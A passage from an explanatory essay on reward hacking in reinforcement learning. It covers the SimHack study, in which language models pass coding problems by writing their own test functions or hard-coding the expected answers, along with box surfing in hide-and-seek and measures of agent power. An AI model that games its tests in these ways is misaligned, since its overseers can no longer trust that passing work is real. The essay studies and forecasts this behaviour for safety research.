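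Amplification explains why an exploit can take over after it has been in the data for some time, as in the StarCraft battles, where reward rose quickly. It explains little about exploits that increase reward slightly from the beginning, such as adding a few more of the right words to a summary. The exploits that emerged gradually in the rubric experiments may be of this kind.

### Can anyone predict the onset?

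If these causes are roughly right, a simple model of sampling and amplification should be able to predict when a known exploit will take over. *SimHack*, published in October 2026, tests this on data from 325 training runs with two language models, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 4B. The runs took about 9,000 GPU hours and follow 33 "recipes", which differ in the model, the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each problem, the learning rate and similar settings.

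The models had to solve programming problems, and the researchers planted one of two loopholes in each run. In 305 runs, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, and a model could pass by writing its own test function. In the other 20, a model could pass by writing code that gave the right answers only for the examples in the prompt. The researchers labelled every attempt as correct, hacking or other.

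SimHack does not simulate the neural network. For each problem, it stores only the probabilities S of the three kinds of attempt, and repeats two operations:

1. It draws a batch of imaginary attempts B at random according to S.
2. It updates the probabilities for all the problems according to the results.

In simplified form, the update is

S(next) ∝ α(B) · S + β(B)

The factor α strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the batch, so an exploit cannot spread unless it appears there. They also let a successful hack on one problem raise the probability of hacking on others, as happens in a real network with shared parameters.

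SimHack applies this update to the log odds, z in the previous derivation. If α left existing tendencies unchanged and β added the same amount each time, hacking would follow the logistic curve exactly. The researchers instead estimated the effects of α and β from a few real runs, so the curve could take other shapes.

For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the onset for the larger model under eight recipes that were not used in the fitting. They then did ten real runs of each recipe. The predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between the predicted and real order of the recipes was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match.

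For comparison, the researchers used five real runs of each recipe to predict the other five, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. The large error shows how much luck affects the onset even when all the settings are the same. SimHack has an advantage here because it can average over 100 simulated runs. It was barely better than five real runs at predicting the early end of the range, the step by which a fifth of runs have begun to hack.

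The average error also makes both methods look slightly more accurate than they are. For one recipe, with a lower learning rate, every error is exactly zero, probably because hacking never reached one half in any of its runs. In that case, SimHack records the last step as the onset. Without this recipe, the average errors would be 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs. Eight recipes is also a small sample for a correlation. Still, the result is good evidence that a model with only sampling, amplification and spread between problems can capture much of the timing.

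The initial hacking rate alone did not determine the onset. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach one half, and runs with the same starting policy but different recipes reached it at very different steps. The logistic equation allows for this because the onset depends on the growth rate k as well as the starting rate. An exploit that starts at 1% and grows with k = 0.05 reaches one half after 92 updates, while one that starts at 0.1% with k = 0.1 takes 69.

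Onset came earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem. An exploit with a 0.1% chance per attempt has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 attempts and a 6.2% chance among 64. If it is the only attempt that passes, its advantage also grows, from 3.9 standard deviations in a group of 16 to 7.9 in a group of 64. But SimHack measures onset in steps, and a step with 64 attempts per problem uses four times as much data as one with 16. An earlier onset does not necessarily mean that the model needed fewer attempts to learn the exploit.

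Training on easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many of the other orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when correct attempts are rarer and compete less with the hacks. Hacking seems to have become more rewarding relative to honest attempts, which agrees with Wu and Tang's result. This explanation is after the fact, though, because the comparison changed the order of the problems without separately controlling how much reward honest attempts earned.

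The researchers also used SimHack to choose a better order for the problems. They designed several orders by hand, then tested the four with the best predictions in real runs. Hacking took over an average of 96.6% later than with four standard orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before then. But two of the standard orders put the easiest or the most hackable problems first, so they may have been easy to beat.

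The runs with the second loophole clearly show amplification. Early in training, most attempts that passed only the visible examples were ordinary wrong solutions, and code that simply listed the expected answers was much rarer. Yet the rare behaviour eventually dominated. When the researchers ranked problems by how strongly a hack on one would encourage hacking on others, the top three all produced shortcuts of this harmful kind. Counting the most frequent failures at the start would have identified the wrong behaviour.

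None of this tests the effect of missing skills, because both loopholes take a single step that the models could already perform. SimHack also can't predict an exploit that nobody knows about, because it needs a detector for the exploit and earlier runs in which the exploit spread. If a model found an unforeseen way to pass, the attempt would count as "other", or as "correct" if it passed the full set of tests. The starting probabilities for the first loophole come from 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems, about a million in all, so an exploit with a chance of 10⁻⁶ per attempt might well not appear among them. To forecast box surfing with SimHack's method, OpenAI's researchers would have needed earlier runs in which the surfing was already labelled.

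## What the agents had failed to represent

The environment allowed surfing from the first game, so the seekers themselves must have lacked something until they began to surf. It could have been one of four things, each with a different remedy. An agent may lack one of the individual actions that make up the option. It may be unable to represent the situation in which the option works. Its policy or value function may give the option too little weight. Or it may plan with a world model that predicts the option's consequences incorrectly.

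| What may be missing | Did the seekers lack it before they surfed? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions | No | They could move and grab from the first game |
| Means to describe the situation | No | The same network later surfed with the same inputs |
| Weight in the policy | Yes | They surfed rarely or never |
| Weight in the value function | Probably | An inference from how value functions learn |
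| A correct world model | The question does not arise | They had no explicit world model |

### Actions the agent does not have

In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) study an agent that knows only some of the available actions and cannot use the others. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment, including its situations, actions, rewards and the rules for how one situation leads to another. The agent also has an "explore" action, which does nothing except sometimes reveal a new action. Their example is a first-time video game player who tries the arrow keys, unaware that the game also responds to eye movements.

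Whether the agent ever learns to play nearly as well as possible depends on how its chance of a discovery changes as it keeps exploring. Suppose that one action remains to be found, and let D(t) be the chance that the t-th attempt reveals it after all the earlier ones have failed. If the values of D(t) add up to infinity, the agent will find the action sooner or later. If they add up to a finite number and no single attempt is certain to succeed, the agent may never find it. With D(t) = 1/(t + 1)², for example, the chance of having found nothing after t attempts is

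(t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

which falls towards one half but never gets there. With D(t) = 1/(t + 1), which shrinks more slowly, the chance is 1/(t + 1), or 1% after 99 attempts.

The seekers had every basic move they needed. But Halpern and colleagues point out that in robotics an "action" can also mean a useful sequence of basic moves, and surfing is such a sequence. The seekers explore these sequences through the randomness in their policy. If the chance of an accidental surf stays constant, some seeker will eventually surf. But if the policy becomes less random quickly enough, the chances may add up to a finite number, and some training runs would never find surfing, however long they lasted.

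When an agent lacks an individual action, something has to add it. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), an expert's advice introduces the agent to situations and actions it did not know about. Evolutionary search can add actions without an expert if it also changes the body. Karl Sims's jumping creatures threw themselves into the air by knocking two of their own parts together. An ancestor without two suitable parts would not have had that option, whatever its neural network did. Among the simulator exploits, this is the clearest example of an option that was not available to an agent, although the ancestor lacked a body part rather than a way to describe the option.

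### Means to describe the situation

The seekers received the positions and velocities of the boxes in view, and the sizes of those whose shape varied. Baker and colleagues designed the policy network to combine each object's data with the agent's own, so it could pick up relations such as the distance to a box. The network then related the objects to one another and passed the result to a memory. A seeker on top of a box could therefore take into account that it had just gone up a ramp, even with the ramp out of view.

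The network's eventual surfing is better evidence of what it could represent than its design is. Training changed the network's parameters but not its inputs, actions or size, so it had the means to represent surfing from the start.

The same argument applies to every discovery an agent makes while training with a fixed network design. If the network cannot express an option, the agent will not discover it, early or late, until someone changes the network or its inputs. We would therefore have to look for such cases among the options that agents missed, not in collections of surprising behaviour. Suppose that seekers could ride only red boxes and could not see colour. They could learn to try one box after another, but not to go straight to a red one.

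The novelty bonus that counted only the boxes' positions is close to a real example of a failure of representation. The bonus was the same whether an agent rode a box or dragged it along the same path, although the policy could have distinguished the two.

An agent can use an option without being able to describe why it works. Robert Feldt's brake programs benefited from a numerical overflow, and Adrian Thompson's circuit relied on the manufacturing quirks of its chip, but neither needed to represent what it exploited. Trial and selection require only that the program can produce the behaviour and that the score rises when it does.

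### Too little weight

A policy can give each action in an option a substantial probability and still almost never carry out the whole option. Suppose a seeker on top of a box must keep the grab action on for 20 steps in a row to complete a ride, and turns it on with a probability of 50% at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of a full ride is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. At 90% per step, it is 12%. In either case, someone who inspected the policy one action at a time would find no action missing.

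The value function can leave out surfing without being wrong, because it estimates the reward under the current policy, which hardly ever surfs. In the earlier example, a seeker that surfed finished with 24 points and one that stayed locked out finished with −144. Suppose that a seeker has the chance to surf and takes it once in 1,000 times. If we ignore discounting, the correct value of its situation is

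0.001 × 24 + 0.999 × (−144) = −143.8

A value function that predicts −143.8 is accurate, even though a seeker that always surfed would earn 168 points more. So an agent can fail to represent surfing without making any error.

It is harder to find out whether the network contained unused information about riding. A small classifier trained on the network's memory could test whether the network already predicted, before any seeker surfed, that a grabbed box would move with the agent on top of it. Baker and colleagues don't report such a test, but they used a similar method for the counting task among their transfer tests. They froze the policy network and trained a small classifier to read the answer from its memory. A network from the first stage of training did much better than networks from later stages, so training can also remove information that an agent once had.

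Qwen 3 32B, which used few exploits unless EleutherAI's prompt asked for them, likewise lacked weight and not means.

### World models that allow too much or too little

The hide-and-seek agents consisted of a policy network and a value network, and neither was trained to predict what the environment would do next. Their memory may have contained some implicit predictions. A statement such as "the seekers did not know that a box could carry them" is an inference from their behaviour, which no one has confirmed by examining the network. The seekers would have behaved the same way if the network had contained the information without using it.

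Agents that do plan with a world model can go wrong when the model allows something impossible or rules out something possible. The learned simulators for four-legged robots made the first kind of error, and tests outside the simulators exposed it.

A model that leaves out real options is harder to correct than one that includes imaginary ones. If an agent's model predicts that a grabbed box will stay put while the agent stands on it, the agent will not plan to ride the box, so it will collect no experience that contradicts the prediction. The error can persist until the agent acts at random, departs from its plan or sees another agent ride a box. We therefore expect planning agents to overlook real options for longer than they pursue imaginary ones, at least if someone tests their plans in the real environment.

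### A theory of affordances for learning agents

Leaving options out of a model can also be deliberate. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) adapts Gibson's idea of affordances to reinforcement learning so that agents can ignore most of what they might do.

Their theory starts from intents. An intent for an action gives, for each situation, the result that the action is supposed to have, expressed as a probability distribution over next situations. An action satisfies its intent in situation s to degree ε if

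d( I(s), P(s) ) ≤ ε

Here I(s) is the intended distribution, P(s) is the one the environment produces, and d is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Suppose "left" is meant to move an agent one cell left, but 30% of the time the agent stays where it is. Then d is 0.3, so the action satisfies the intent if ε is 0.4 but not if ε is 0.2.

In this theory, an affordance is the set of all pairs of situation and action in which the action satisfies its intent, whether or not it helps earn reward. In the paper's example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone about to go to bed. A partial model makes predictions only for the pairs in the affordance, and the planner treats all other pairs as impossible.

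There are good reasons to do this. A planner with fewer actions to consider finishes sooner, and a model with less to predict needs less data. Khetarpal and colleagues derive a limit on how much value an agent loses, compared with the best possible policy, when it plans with a partial model learned from data:

loss ≤ 2R / (1 − γ)² · ( 2γε + √( log(2AΠ/δ) / 2n ) )

R is the largest possible reward, γ the discount, A the number of pairs in the affordance, Π the number of policies that planning could produce, and n the amount of data. The limit holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A larger affordance increases A and Π, which increases the loss from inaccurate predictions, while more data reduces that loss.

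The formula has no term for valuable actions that the affordance leaves out, but the experiments show that omitting them makes planning worse. In a maze of 19 by 19 cells, with data from 25 to 200 short random walks, agents planned best with an affordance of intermediate size. Their models were inaccurate when the affordance was larger, and they lacked moves they needed when it was smaller. With more data, they did better with a larger affordance.

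In another experiment, an agent moved about in a box with an impassable wall across it. Given a longer push than any in its training data, an ordinary model predicted that the agent would go through the wall. The affordance filter correctly ruled out the push, so the partial model did not have to predict its result.

If the seekers had planned with a partial model, the wording of the intents would have determined whether the model included surfing. Suppose the intent of a push is "the agent ends up further along in the direction of the push". A seeker that pushes itself while standing on a grabbed box satisfies this intent, because the box slides along beneath it. Riding would then be part of the affordance, and given data from such situations, a planner could combine it with the earlier steps. If the intent were instead "the agent ends up further along the floor", the same push would not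 satisfy it, and the planner would treat riding as impossible. A designer who had never thought of surfing would have no particular reason to prefer one wording to the other.

The theory thus explains how a sensible agent could come to leave out a valuable option, but it does not explain the history of box surfing, because the hide-and-seek agents had no intents and no partial model, and the theory does not address how long an agent will overlook an option. Khetarpal and colleagues acknowledge that having to specify the intents in advance is a limitation, and they suggest that agents might learn them. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to language models and to abstract actions. The extended version fits surfing better, since surfing takes many steps, but its partial models still depend on intents.

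### A theory of growing awareness

Economists have studied what people should believe after they discover a possibility they had not considered. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) starts with lists of the acts and consequences a person knows about. A "state" specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, and discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8.

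In ordinary Bayesian updating, new information rules out some states, and the rest share out the lost probability in proportion to what they already had. Karni and Vierø derive the reverse rule from assumptions about consistent choice. When a new consequence creates new states, these take probability from the old ones in fixed proportion. If the new states receive a total probability q, each old probability p becomes

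(1 − q) p

and the ratio between any two old probabilities stays the same.

A designer might watch hide-and-seek after the hiders have learned to lock the ramps, and expect the fort to hold in 90% of games and a seeker to get in over a ramp in the other 10%. Then a seeker rides in on a box. If the designer now gives that outcome 20%, the other two fall to 72% and 8%, and their ratio is still nine to one.

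The same rule applies when the designer had thought of riding but considered it impossible. The discovery then gives a nonzero probability to a state the designer had already considered, instead of adding a new one.

A new act has a different effect, because it divides each old state into several. Suppose the designer gave a ramp attack a 10% chance of working but had never thought of a box attack. Once the designer thinks of the box attack, the 90% for a failed ramp attack splits into cases where a box attack would work and cases where it would not, perhaps 54% and 36%. The designer still gives the ramp attack a 90% chance of failing, but should now put the chance that at least one of the attacks would succeed at 64%.

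We can describe surfing in any of these ways. It is a new consequence if we list "gets in on a box" as an outcome, and a new act if we list only "gets in" and "stays out". OpenAI said it had not known that its environment supported some of the strategies. That remark fits either a new act or one that the designers had thought impossible.

The theory's advice for after the discovery is sensible, because surfing gave the designers no reason to discard what they had learned about forts and ramps. But keeping the proportions fixed is not always reasonable. A designer who has just been badly wrong about locked ramps might also doubt the nine-to-one ratio, since it came from the same poor judgement. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the theory in one respect by letting a discovery rule out states that had seemed possible, as surfing ruled out any state in which locked ramps left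 seekers with no way in.

The theory is less useful before the discovery, because it does not predict when someone will become aware of a possibility or how much probability the new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø reply, fairly, that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply people's starting probabilities either. But OpenAI's researchers needed q when they decided that ramp defence was probably the last stage. Karni and Vierø (2014) later modelled people who assign a probability to discovering things they cannot yet imagine. A designer could use such a probability to decide how long to keep watching the games, but would have to choose it by judgement.

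Neither version describes the seekers. Their policy consisted of probabilities for what they would do, and the theory concerns beliefs about what will happen.

### What a measure of power would miss

Some researchers want to measure how much power an agent has, for example to notice when an AI system gains too much power or people lose it. If the measure relies on a model that omits an option, the measure will not count the power that option gives.

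Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can transmit to what it will later observe. In symbols, for a situation s, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

where A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is what it observes afterwards, I is the information that one carries about the other, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. Attainable utility is the reward that an agent could expect for a given goal if it pursued that goal as well as possible from now on.

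If actions have deterministic results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. Suppose a seeker can reach any of an arena's 100 cells by the end of a game and observes only its final cell. The hiders then build a fort around four cells and lock the ramps. In a model without surfing, the seeker can reach only the other 96 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 96 ≈ 6.58 bits. But the seeker can ride a box into the fort, so its true empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits.

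The gap is only 0.06 bits, but it decides the game because the hiders are in those four cells. Blocking ten cells in an empty corner instead would reduce the seeker's empowerment to 6.49 bits, so by this measure the corner would matter more than the fort.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's estimate of it, which a poor world model can distort. Actual empowerment depends on the agent's body and world, so the seekers' would have been 6.64 bits both before and after they discovered surfing, and only an estimate of it could have changed.

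The model in the example leaves out an option. A separate problem is that empowerment treats all cells alike, which Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) examine in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They prove that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can prefer to give them broad influence over things irrelevant to any of their goals. They also compare empowerment with a measure of how likely the person would be to achieve each of a range of goals. In random simulated environments, the scores they studied agreed on the best situation about half the time.

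Measuring by goals reveals the gap only if someone picks the right goals. If each cell counts as a goal, the average chance of attaining a goal is 96% in the old model and 100% in reality, again a small difference. But for the single goal of getting into the fort, the chance is 0% in the old model and 100% in reality. Attainable utility for that goal shows the same jump.

Empowerment can also be made more selective. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to pick out the parts of the future that count. If the sensor registers only whether the seeker is inside the fort, the seeker's true empowerment is one bit, because it can choose between two outcomes. In the old model it has only one outcome, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The sensor makes the omission more important by turning a small error into a large one, but it doesn't correct the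 old model.

### Using the simulator instead

One reply to the fort example is that the researchers can measure a seeker's power with the simulator instead of the seeker's own model. The simulator permits surfing, so an exact calculation based on it would count all 100 cells before any seeker had ever surfed.

This is correct in principle, but the calculation is far too large. If a seeker needs 60 steps to surf and has only two choices at each step, there are 2⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁸. Even the rebuilt hide-and-seek simulator, at 1.9 million steps per second, would need more than a million years to try them one after another. A program can save time by treating similar situations as one, but somebody has to decide which ones are similar. If the program records only which cell the seeker is in, it will treat a seeker on top of a box the same as one on the floor and may miss surfing.

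*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes that exact empowerment is "notoriously expensive to compute" and often can only be approximated. Approximations can miss the same options that agents miss. If random play leads to surfing once in a billion games, a sample of a million random games has a 0.1% chance of containing an example. The 2026 paper on groups of agents avoids such sampling by treating actions as small disturbances to what would happen anyway and keeping only their linear effects. That works for small changes, such as a seeker rolling a little further to the left, but we would not expect it to reveal that the seeker could fetch a box, climb a ramp and ride over a wall.

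A designer's model would be quicker to use than the simulator, but OpenAI's designers did not anticipate surfing, so their model would probably have given 6.58 bits as well. The real world has no exact simulator, and any model of it will omit something.

Another possibility is to estimate power from records of what agents have done. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose such an estimate for the people who use a deployed AI system. It compares how often people achieve a goal when they pursue it with how often the goal would come about by chance. The estimate requires no model of the environment, but it leaves out options that nobody has used. Applied to the seekers, it would have shown a jump in power when they learned to surf, even though the environment had always permitted surfing.

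Researchers could test this directly with saved copies of the hide-and-seek network from before and after the discovery. They could train one model on games from before and another on games from after, calculate a seeker's empowerment and attainable utility with each, and compare the results with a simulation in which seekers are known to surf. Baker and colleagues published the code for their environments, but their paper does not report any such measurement. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran their simulations in random environments that last a single step, which cannot contain an option that takes several steps. The figures of 6.58 and 6.64 bits therefore only illustrate what could go wrong.
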